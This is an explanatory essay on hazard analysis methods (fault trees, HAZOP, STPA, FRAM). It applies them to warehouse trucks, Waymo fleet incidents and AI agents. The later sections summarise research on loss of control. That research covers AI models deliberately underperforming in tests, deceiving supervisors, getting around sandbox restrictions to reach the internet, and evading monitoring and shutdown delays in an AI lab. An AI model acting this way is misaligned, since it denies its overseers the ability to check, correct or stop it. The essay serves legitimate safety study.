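In *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2023) list among the advantages of fault trees that they rest on probability theory and help specialists from different fields communicate. The weaknesses they list are that basic events aren't always independent, suitable data are hard to collect, and validating the tree requires expert judgement. Leveson and Thomas go further and doubt that anyone can calculate a meaningful failure probability for software.

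Multiplying failure probabilities can mislead, as an example in Weast's paper shows. He takes 2 × 10⁻⁵ as a human driver's probability of an injury crash in an hour, and supposes that each of two sensing systems is only that good. He assumes the systems fail independently and squares the figure to get 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which he describes as "50,000 times better than a human driver". With a correlation of just 0.01, the formula from Gottschalk and colleagues gives about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 100 times better. The correlation matters far more here than the quality of either system.

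The multiplication also leaves out how long each failure lasts. Jahanian's formula gives the frequency of a double failure as the product of the two frequencies multiplied by the sum of the two durations. Weast says that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours will fail together once in 100 million hours. That is correct only if the two durations add up to one hour. If mud covers a camera for a week, the systems will fail together about once in 600,000 hours.

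Supporters of numerical trees could reply that both mistakes are easy to find because Weast wrote his assumptions down. A manager who says that two sensors are "very safe" gives a reviewer nothing to correct. It is also hard to see how anyone would have chosen between a better scanner and a closed cold-store door without at least rough figures.

Showing that the two systems' misses are independent takes about as many encounters as the direct test it was meant to replace. To show with 95% confidence that double misses happen in fewer than 1 encounter in a million, the warehouse would need about 3 million encounters without one, or eight years of operation. Testing each system separately against a target of 1 in 1,000 takes only about 3,700 encounters without a miss. But the separate results can be combined only if the misses are independent, and by the reasoning of Gottschalk and colleagues,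 proving a low enough correlation again takes roughly 3 million encounters. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce test driving for cars and found that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings.

A reasonable compromise is to calculate each AND gate twice, first by multiplying the probabilities, which assumes the events are independent, and then by taking the smallest probability. The second result is an upper limit because, as Jahanian notes, a cut set can't be more probable than its least probable event, however dependent the events are. For a double miss, the two results are 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, so the interval between strikes could be anywhere from 1,000 days down to 4 days. If the trucks were acceptable even at the pessimistic limit, nobody would need to measure the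 correlation. A strike every 4 days isn't acceptable, so the warehouse has to gather data on double misses or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on either sensor system, such as a lower speed limit.

A fault tree without probabilities is still worth building when the design is new or the data are poor. Its minimal cut sets show how many things have to go wrong before someone gets hurt. In the warehouse tree, a person who steps out too close to a truck is in danger even if both sensor systems work perfectly. Better sensors won't help in that case, but mirrors at the corners or slower trucks might. For each cut set with several failures, the analyst can then look for a single condition that could cause them all.

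Uber could have built a fault tree before the Tempe crash without estimating any probabilities. With the Volvo's own emergency braking active, the car would have hit a pedestrian only if Uber's software, the operator and the Volvo's system all failed. Uber disabled the Volvo's system, so a collision required only the first two failures. Those two are not independent, because automation complacency makes operators pay less attention the more rarely the software fails.

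## Finding hazards that arise only in fleets and groups of machines

Fog at the cold-store door can defeat both the scanner and the camera on every truck that comes through that morning. A fault tree for a single truck gives the chance of a collision in each encounter, but it doesn't show whether the collisions will happen one at a time or together. Fleets create hazards of their own in three main ways: identical machines make the same mistake at once, machines react to one another in a loop, or many machines need one limited resource at the same moment.

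### The same mistake in every machine

Suppose the warehouse puts up a sign that closes an aisle for repairs, and each driver has a 1 in 100 chance of misreading it. Twenty human drivers who misread signs independently will average 0.2 misreadings, and the chance that all 20 drive into the closed aisle is 1 in 10⁴⁰. Twenty trucks that run the same program may also average 0.2 misreadings, but if the program misreads the sign in one truck, it misreads it in all of them, so the chance that all 20 drive in is 1 in 100. If a risk assessment gives only the average, the two fleets will look equally risky.

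In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi misjudged the path of a pickup under tow and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup, according to Ferra.ru's *Самоуправляемые автомобили Waymo дважды столкнулись с одним и тем же грузовиком*, a short Russian news item. Nobody was hurt. Human drivers can learn from seeing someone else's accident, but the other Waymos presumably had the same weakness until the company finished updating its fleet a month later.

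CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a similar case in which three Waymo robotaxis entered the same construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. An investigator would need the cars' logs to establish whether each car misread the closure independently or the later cars followed the first. Better recognition of cones would help in either case, but the way the cars respond to one another would need to change only if the later cars followed the first.

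### Machines that react to one another

Two trucks meet in an aisle that is too narrow for them to pass. Each backs off, waits five seconds, finds the way clear and drives forward again. Because both follow the same rule with the same timing, they can repeat this until a battery runs flat. Randomizing the wait would fix this. If each truck picks 5 or 10 seconds at random, the two will choose the same wait half the time, and the chance that they are still blocking each other after ten attempts is 1 in 1,024.

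Other loops get worse as the group grows. Suppose each truck in a queue reacts slightly late and therefore brakes 20% harder than the truck ahead. If the first slows at 0.5 m/s², the third brakes at 0.72 m/s², which is harmless. The ninth would have to brake at about 2.15 m/s², but its brakes manage only 2 m/s² on a dry floor, so it may run into the truck in front. A supplier who tested with only three trucks would miss this hazard.

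ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes a video in which two Waymo cars apparently collided on a residential street in San Francisco. A third Waymo seems to have detected them and stopped too, and the three cars blocked the road. Stopping for an obstacle is sensible for one car, but when the obstacle is another stopped car, someone outside the cars may have to separate them.

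### One operator for 20 trucks

All the warehouse's trucks share one remote operator. Suppose each truck needs her help once every two hours, for three minutes each time. Twenty trucks then make ten requests an hour, which keeps her busy half the time. If the requests arrive at random, a truck waits less than two minutes on average, so a manager might reasonably conclude that she could look after more trucks.

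Then the warehouse lights fail and all 20 trucks request help at once. The operator attends to the first immediately, the second waits three minutes and the last waits 19 × 3 = 57 minutes. Two operators would cut the longest wait to 27 minutes, and four would cut it to 12.

These figures assume that each truck sends only one request. If the lights stay off and each truck has to send another request after every ten minutes of driving, the operator can still answer only 20 requests an hour, or one per truck. Each truck then drives for ten minutes an hour and waits for the other 50, so about 17 of the 20 trucks are standing in the aisles at any moment.

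### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask a remote agent to confirm that it should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, leaving some cars waiting at junctions for an answer.

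The most detailed accounts are Waymo's own filing, Waymo (2026), and the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Both were filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. The timeline below combines them with the utility's start time, reported by Smart Cities Dive, and text messages quoted in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

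| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First signs of dark traffic signals, according to Waymo |
| 1:09 p.m. | Start of the "significant outage", according to the utility |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, where they have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power; emergency dispatchers start calling its hotline |
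| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo that is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports |
| 8:24 p.m. | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear |

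Waymo counted 829 cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both mistakenly counted stops as cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The number of stops also overstates the trouble at dark signals, because it includes cars caught in ordinary jams. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Even so, the stops add up to at least 53 hours, since each lasted at least two minutes.

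The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on for 53 minutes. The hotline was thus a second shared resource that ran short along with the first. The city acknowledges it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

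The backlog resembles the warehouse example in which the lights stay off. The 829 cars crossed an average of about eight dark signals each, so a car that had received an answer at one junction could still send a question at the next. This may also explain why most reports came after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension ended new trips, but hundreds of cars were still among the dark signals, and many had to cross them to get back to a depot.

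### Whose failure it was

Koopman told Fortune that the blackout appeared to expose an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. The timeline supports him, since Waymo waited nearly an hour after the requests began to surge. Waymo had also had a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline during another city emergency without getting an effective response. It dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

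Still, the cars' software was part of the cause. Waymo had programmed them to wait for an answer, and some waited in the middle of a road. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford CIS, Smith writes that a car arguably deserves a lower classification of automation if it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An operator who answers requests in the order they arrive may spend time on a car that can't move until another has gone, so Smith suggests treating the cars as parts of one system.

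Waymo says that it set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. An analyst would understandably have approved the original rule, because for one car at one dark signal, asking a person is safer than guessing and delays the car by perhaps a minute. KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars, and presumably not all of the operators work at the same time.

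Regulators have so far produced more questions and new rules than findings about the cause. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed its totals three weeks later, but in February the city still did not have the location and duration of each stop. Waymo also told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for its rulemaking. According to a later CPUC document, a commissioner in April added to the agenda the broader question of what further reporting and safety protocols robotaxis need.

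In the same month, the DMV adopted rules that require companies to respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and to report when their vehicles become immobilised (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet, which matters because the blackout would have caused little trouble with only ten cars. The 30-second rule would have spared dispatchers their time on hold, but San Francisco's fire department says that remote operators sometimes can't move a car even when they answer promptly.

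### HAZOP and fault trees in a quarry

An analyst can look for some fleet hazards by applying HAZOP to the messages that machines exchange. *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA* (Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat) does this for a quarry where driverless, battery-powered haulers carry rock to a crusher. Another crusher or a wheel loader fills the haulers, and a site management system assigns their missions and keeps them apart.

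Ul Muram and colleagues divided the quarry into eight systems, listed the messages between them and adapted the guidewords to communication. For example, "more" can mean that a message reaches too many machines or arrives repeatedly, and "reverse" means that the sender and receiver have changed places. For each plausible deviation, they recorded causes, consequences and a recommendation. They then built fault trees with human injury, machine damage and mission failure as the top events. These are some of the hazards they found between machines:

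| Guideword | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The loader's or crusher's position arrives late | A hauler comes too close to another machine |
| More | The site system receives the same message twice | A machine comes too close to another machine or a person |
| Other than | A hauler receives the wrong travel path | The hauler enters an area where people are working |
| Other than | A mission goes to the wrong hauler | The hauler injures someone or damages a machine |

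The method is systematic and takes little effort, and an engineer who studied only the hauler would probably have missed several of these hazards. But some of the remedies are weak. For the wrong travel path, Ul Muram and colleagues recommend an efficient networking protocol, which would not help when the cause is a wrong human command. Checking each path against a map of the areas where people are working would be more useful.

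Most of the hazards that Ul Muram and colleagues call emergent begin with a fault, such as a lost signal or a mistaken command, that one machine passes to another. When 20 warehouse trucks all take a detour through the packing area, every message is correct and on time, so a table of such faults would not include the problem. The guidewords also apply to only one message at a time. A team could add "all at once" to the list, so that "truck asks for help" would lead them to consider many trucks asking at the same time, as in the blackout.

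The fault trees have a related weakness. To avoid errors, Ul Muram and colleagues removed events that occurred more than once, because such events upset simple arithmetic. But an event that appears in several branches is a shared dependency, which an analyst of a fleet should look for first. The trees also contain no probabilities, so they provide little support for the conclusion that communication failure is the most vulnerable point.

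### Requirements for the whole group

Researchers who study robot swarms start with what the group as a whole must do. A swarm is a large group of fairly simple robots that coordinate without a central controller. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process for assuring the safety of a swarm's emergent behaviour. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), which takes its requirements from that process, reports that it has six stages, derives from a method for assuring machine learning and emphasises specifying the swarm's emergent properties over the behaviour of individual robots.

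For the warehouse, such a specification might require that no more than three trucks stand in the main aisle at once, and that no truck or queue of trucks blocks a fire exit for more than 30 seconds. A truck can't meet the first requirement alone, and nobody can test it on one truck. That requirement is easier to enforce here than in a swarm because the fleet manager can hold trucks back, but a mistake in the fleet manager's program would affect all 20 trucks.

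*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* also describes models that represent a swarm as a whole, which suits large swarms. The calculation that about 17 trucks would be standing still is a small example, because it counts the trucks in each state without tracking individual trucks. That makes it quick, but it can't show whether one of the 17 is blocking a fire exit. For that, the analyst needs a simulation that gives every truck a position.

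### A procedure for the warehouse

The analyst can begin by listing everything that more than one truck depends on. Some dependencies are easy to overlook. In San Francisco, one power cut put out the traffic lights and affected Waymo's own facilities. Smith points out that if the wireless networks had failed too, the cars could not have received remote help.

For each item on the list, the analyst then asks what would happen if every truck used it, lost it or got the same wrong answer from it at the same time. The warehouse's list might begin like this (the figures are invented).

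| Shared by the trucks | If it affects all 20 at once | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | The last truck waits 57 minutes | One answer for all trucks with the same question |
| Person detector | Every truck misses the new dark coats on the same morning | Lower speed for the whole fleet after the first miss |
| Wireless network | Every truck stops where it is, perhaps in front of an exit | Trucks clear the exits before they stop, without needing the network |
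| Four chargers | With one-hour charges, the last truck waits four hours | Staggered charging, so that batteries don't all run low together |
| Main aisle | Every truck takes the detour through the packing area | A limit of two trucks in that area |

Analysts also need to check whether safeguards create hazards when they act on many cars at once. Waymo can now mark a district as blacked out, which gives all the cars there more context and reduces their requests for help. This is much better than answering hundreds of identical questions, but if someone marks the wrong district, every car in it will have the same wrong information. By contrast, the remote agent's wrong "No" about the school bus in Austin went to only one car. The DMV's new rules require companies to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. If several hundred cars leave by the same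 few streets, they could block the fire engines that the order was meant to help.

In the last step, the analyst simulates all 20 trucks together with the operator, the chargers and the people in the aisles, and varies how many trucks have a problem at once. The full number matters because if only three trucks request help together, the last waits six minutes and the design appears to work. Waymo likewise says that its confirmation checks were effective in smaller outages.

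Ul Muram and colleagues mention SimHAZAN, a method that simulates how one machine's deviant behaviour affects the others. They warn that such simulations can produce thousands or millions of logs, each with tens of thousands of entries, which people can hardly read. The analyst should therefore decide beforehand what to measure, such as the longest time an exit stays blocked, and replay only the worst runs.

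A simulation will miss any dependency that its programmers left out. If the operator's office shares an electrical circuit with the warehouse lights, a power failure will blank the real operator's screen, but the simulated operator will keep answering requests every three minutes. The programmers also have to guess how people will behave. In San Francisco, an Uber driver swerved between five Waymos at one junction to collect a passenger. In a warehouse, pickers may squeeze between stopped trucks, and an operator with 19 trucks waiting may start to approve requests without checking them properly.

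Drills can expose some of these gaps. San Francisco wants robotaxi companies to test their emergency plans with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, if an agency asks, on the road. Koopman, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), wants regulators to make the companies prove they can handle an earthquake. The warehouse can run a simpler drill on a Sunday, with nobody on foot in the aisles, by switching off the lights while all 20 trucks are working and timing how long the last truck waits for an answer.

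## Applying hazard analysis to AI agents that act through software

Suppose the warehouse company also installs an AI agent in its office. The agent is a program built around a large language model. It plans a task, calls software tools such as email or a code editor, reads the results and decides what to do next. This one answers customers, books lorries and can edit the fleet manager's settings. A customer writes that his order is urgent, and the agent raises the order's priority so far that trucks start cutting through the packing area. This puts the packers in danger, even though the agent acts only through software.

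### What carries over from machines

Much of the analysis stays the same. The company can still list the losses it won't accept, work out which commands could lead to them and check who receives feedback. Like the truck's "resume travel", the command "change priority" is harmless in most situations and unsafe in a few. Stopping the agent can also be unsafe. If someone interrupts it halfway through replacing a file, it may have deleted the old version without writing the new one, much as a hard stop can throw a raised load off the truck's forks.

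In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI developers should adapt hazard analysis methods from system safety engineering and have done little of this so far. Khlaaf also warns that many techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, don't transfer to learned models.

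The office agent's scope is much harder to write down than that of a forklift that carries pallets, because the agent's task is whatever someone types. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots that follow instructions in everyday language, argues that hazard analysis based on a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", fails when each new instruction can create a new behaviour.

The agent's surroundings include every system that its accounts can reach, and the systems connected to those. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that there is no standard way to list these dependencies when setting the scope of the analysis. The company can at least list the agent's accounts and permissions, but a single entry such as "web browser" gives the agent access to millions of other computers.

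A supplier can state a truck's top speed before delivery, but an agent's abilities may surprise even its developer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour can change qualitatively with its size, its instructions or further training. Developers of the most capable models often respond by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds treat ability as a stand-in for risk and often neglect context. The office agent's skill at editing code, for example, is harmless in a test copy of the fleet manager but dangerous in the live one.

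### PHASE and the people who build the system

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, investigated how much analysts must change STPA to use it on AI. They applied it to a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They gathered information from publications and developers. For the image generators, they also held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. They drew three control diagrams for each system, covering parts of its development and use.

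The steps of STPA needed few changes. Rismani and colleagues widened the range of losses beyond injury and damage to include, for the image generators, loss of creativity and diversity. They used their experience to write PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for analysts with no training in system safety.

Several of the problems they found are in how people communicate. In one diagram, a responsible-AI analyst gives safety requirements to a product manager, who passes them on to the data scientists. The data scientists give the analyst no feedback, so the analyst can't tell whether the training data meet the requirements. Someone who tested only the finished image generator might see harmful pictures but not the missing feedback.

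The diagrams also show who controls whom, which can depend on workplace rules. If a hospital requires its doctors to act on the sepsis alarm, the alarm constrains the doctors. The warehouse should likewise check whether its dispatchers have to accept the agent's bookings, because if they do, they are no longer supervising the agent.

Rismani and colleagues expect mapping control to help with agents too, although none of the three systems in their study was an agent. The study shows that analysts can apply STPA to AI, but it doesn't show that they find more hazards with it than with other methods. The lead author did the analyses, and only four graduate students piloted the guideline. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram of commands and feedback represents collaboration poorly. They also warn that a poor analysis could give outsiders false assurance.

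### Causes of losing control

Some writers use "loss of control" for a sudden escape by a very capable AI, and others for a society that slowly becomes dependent on AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use STPA to sort the possible causes. They consider one simple loop in which people supervise a system containing an AI, intervene by updating it or shutting it down, and observe the results. For each part of the loop, they work out how the AI could contribute to a failure of control.

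Many of the causes don't require a hostile AI. Supervisors may know that they should switch a system off but depend on it too much to do so. They may relax a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong yet, even though that could be luck. The AI may also act faster than they can respond. Another cause is that supervisors may underestimate the AI's abilities, because new ones emerged after testing or because the AI deliberately performed badly in the tests.

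Barrett and colleagues arrange the causes in a table. A safety engineer can use it to trace a hazard back to a characteristic of the AI, such as deception, and a regulator can use it to see which hazards deception might produce.

The worked example is a hypothetical agent that reads suspects' chats for an intelligence agency and flags bomb plots. Human supervisors check samples of the flagged and unflagged conversations, but they might learn little from this. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the agent reads a million conversations a month and misses two that contain plots. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations has about a 1 in 500 chance of including either of them, so supervisors who drew one such sample a month would wait about 40 years, on average, to find a missed plot. The example also includes reports of threats from other sources, which would probably be more useful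 feedback.

Barrett and colleagues found their framework straightforward to apply, but they designed it themselves and tried it on an imaginary system. They leave out groups of agents, AI that changes its own training and people who sabotage the controls. They intend the table as a set of prompts, much like the guidewords in HAZOP, and don't claim that it is complete.

### A coding agent inside an AI laboratory

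When an AI developer uses agents to write its own code, the agents may work on the software that tests or monitors them. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to this situation in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably check, undo or stop the changes that AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

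They reconstructed a generic laboratory from public material, such as companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and the relevant laws, rather than observing a real one, and filled some gaps with assumptions. The reconstructed laboratory has automated monitoring, human code review and sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running agents. Sandboxes are not a dependable boundary. Carlucci and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview documents incidents in which the model got around restrictions to reach the internet.

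**Responsibilities.** Analysts use System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) when a system exists only as a description. They read a document about how the system is meant to operate and look for incomplete control loops, unassigned responsibilities and poor coordination. Carlucci and colleagues compiled such a document from the public sources and listed 21 control relationships in it. Four had no named controller:

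- maintaining the policy on what the model may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use;
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls;
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

A laboratory may have assigned all four without publishing the names, so these gaps in the public record may not exist in practice. Carlucci and colleagues also conclude that the sources name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. However, their own table includes an executive safety officer who can restrict the scope of deployment, which weakens this conclusion. The missing name matters most when a pause is urgent and staff have no time to work out who has the authority to order it.

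Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to examine the command "kill instance", which the safety team uses to shut down one running copy of the agent. The command can come too late because the team needs approval first or because the warning is waiting in a queue. According to the public sources, human review begins about 30 minutes after a session ends. If an agent runs a command every ten seconds and one near the start of a two-hour session is harmful, the agent would run about 700 more before the session ended, and a person would review the case about half an hour later. By then, automated systems might already have used the harmful code, and killing the agent would not remove it. The scenario also includes software that immediately blocks some risky actions, but it can block only those it recognises.

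The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to find problems that build up from ordinary variation without any single failure. The analyst describes each activity by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, then links the activities that depend on one another and looks for places where small variations could add up. Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities, including writing code, reviewing it and setting policy, and found four patterns.

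| Pattern | How control weakens |
|---|---|
| Safeguards drift together | Busy staff grant more exceptions, remove alerts that rarely find anything and have less time to review each change |
| A new model arrives | The agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old model |
| The agent's code becomes the norm | Agents write tests and documentation that people later use to judge the agents' work |
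| The explanation guides the review | A reviewer reads the agent's account of the code and looks for what it describes |

The first pattern can do more damage than it seems to. Suppose a laboratory has three independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful changes, so 1 in 1,000 gets past all three. If work pressure doubles each miss rate to 20%, 8 in 1,000 get through.

Tests of the model alone would miss these problems because such tests don't involve the reviewers, the queue or the person who can order a pause. But the study doesn't establish that any of them exists in a real laboratory. FRAM normally relies on watching people work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work should be done. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it is better suited to analysing mistakes by tired reviewers than deliberate evasion of monitoring by an agent.

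Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios for the STPA, and they accept that this may have skewed the results. They rejected fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP on theoretical grounds without trying them, so the study can't show that its three methods find more than those would.

### Can anyone list what a general-purpose agent might do?

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes the bluntest case against using these methods. It argues that an AI in an open world has infinitely many hazards, so nobody can complete even the first step of a safety certification. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a narrower problem, that it is unclear which hazardous events analysts should identify for the most capable AI. For example, it questions whether a badly specified goal is always a hazard or only in a superintelligent system that is scheming. That question doesn't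 arise in STPA, which would treat a badly specified goal as a cause of hazards, just as it would treat worn brakes.

Hazard analysis has never been able to prove that it covers every situation, so the argument from infinity applies a standard that it has never met. A forklift can also meet infinitely many situations, and nobody can prove that its scope statement covers them all. In STPA, the analyst starts from losses, which are far fewer than actions. Whatever the office agent is trying to do, it can endanger the packers only by changing something in the fleet manager or by sending someone a message. The company can put a check at each of those points without predicting the agent's reasons.

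This reply works only if the list of points is short and specific. In the study by Carlucci and colleagues, one unsafe control action is that the agent runs shell commands (direct instructions to the operating system) beyond the scope of its task. That entry is correct, but it covers almost anything a computer can do, so a designer learns little from it about what to block.

Hazard analysis produces more useful entries when the agent has fewer tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a calendar agent that can only list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment at a clinic, and the agent moves a clashing work meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. The agent has revealed private medical information even though no tool failed. Doshi and colleagues use an adapted form of STPA to derive rules, including one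 that event details must not reach people who aren't attending, and they propose separate software to check each email before it goes out. They tested the idea in a formal model, using a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks in the model without the rules, but found none after the rules were added.

The guarantee covers the formal model, not a working product, and it depends on correct privacy labels for the data. Rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest one strict policy that would block email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to list them to find a scheduling clash, so it could never send the notices that another of their rules requires.

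Doshi and colleagues restrict their approach to agents with a specific task because they think the scope of a general-purpose agent is too wide for precise safety requirements. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further, calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggesting simpler systems for many safety-critical uses. This is good advice for the warehouse, where an agent doesn't need the ability to rewrite the fleet manager to hurry one delivery. The company could instead give the agent a single command that moves an order up the queue by at most ten places, and no control over routes or speeds.

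An AI laboratory can't narrow its coding agent like this without losing most of its usefulness. The main reason to use hazard analysis there is that it can cover the organisation around the agent, which is easier to describe than the agent's behaviour. Even if the laboratory can't list everything the agent might do, it can write down who may stop it, time how long stopping takes and name the person who has to approve any change to the alerts.

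## Estimating how many hazards the analysis has missed

Nobody can count the hazards an analysis has missed, but it is possible to estimate their number. It helps to know first how much a list of hazards depends on the method and the analyst. Researchers have tested this by applying several methods to the same machine.

### Comparing methods on the same machine

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven for *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015). The groups analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. Each group used a fault tree on one system, FMEA on another and STPA on the third, so a strong group couldn't improve the results of only one method. The groups had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each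 analysis. They listed safety requirements for the software rather than hazards.

| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The STPA groups' lead in the first column was statistically significant, but part of it reflects extra time. Their share was about 36% larger than the FMEA groups' share, and they worked 23% longer, so their lead per hour was about 10%. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, whereas the others stopped about half an hour early and might have found more if they had continued.

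The scores also depend on how the requirements were counted. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner combined the three lists without merging duplicates. If so, a group that split one requirement into two would have raised its score. They also took some of their requirement types from a book by Leveson, and those types suit her method.

A smaller study gave a more even result. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) had one analyst apply each method to a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes. The FMEA found 21 hazards and the STPA found 22, and the researchers counted 13 in common. STPA gave more detailed causes, such as delayed messages between components. But the FMEA found eight hazards that the STPA missed, which is hard to reconcile with Leveson and Thomas's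 claim that STPA found everything the older methods did in every comparison.

Because only one analyst applied each method, the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had five years in safety research. The study doesn't report how many hours either analysis took. *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System Using STPA*, which first reported the STPA half, describes the effort as moderate.

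The comparison closest to the warehouse concerns driverless machines that carry shipping containers on roads shared with lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023), three researchers carried out an STPA and two others a HAZOP. Both analyses took a similar time and identified mostly similar scenarios, which the researchers attribute to the resemblance between HAZOP's guidewords and STPA's four types of unsafe control action. If "similar time" means elapsed time, the STPA took about 50% more person-hours because its team was larger.

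Heikkilä and colleagues judged the methods by the participants' experience rather than by the number of hazards. They considered HAZOP weaker when a machine works as designed but the design itself is dangerous. STPA required a much deeper understanding, and they found it very hard to judge whether the control diagram was complete.

Some comparisons of methods don't measure how many hazards each one misses. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) evaluates the four methods for automatic emergency braking using a theory of why people accept and use new technology, and discusses combining them. An engineer needs a method that colleagues will use, but a popular method can still miss hazards. *Risk and Safety Management of Autonomous Systems* (Manzur Tirado, Brown and Valdez Banda, 2020) weighs the strengths and weaknesses of each family of methods, without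 a quantitative comparison. It recommends STPA for autonomous ships but warns that STPA takes a lot of experts' time.

The general claim that STPA finds more hazards is therefore not supported once differences in effort, skill and counting methods are considered. STPA does seem to produce fuller explanations of causes, and it prompts analysts to question commands that a machine carries out exactly as intended. A team that already knows HAZOP well could reasonably keep it and use STPA for the decisions and handovers.

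All three studies that compared results measured the methods only against each other, so a hazard that every team missed could not affect the scores. A blind test would be more informative. The organisers would give each team a description of a machine as it was before a known accident, then check whether the team found the cause. For the Uber test vehicle that crashed in Tempe, a team would score if it asked what happens to a pedestrian's previous positions when the software reclassifies her. Nearly all safety engineers have heard of that crash, though, so an obscure accident would make a better test.

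### Matching methods to the six kinds of hazard

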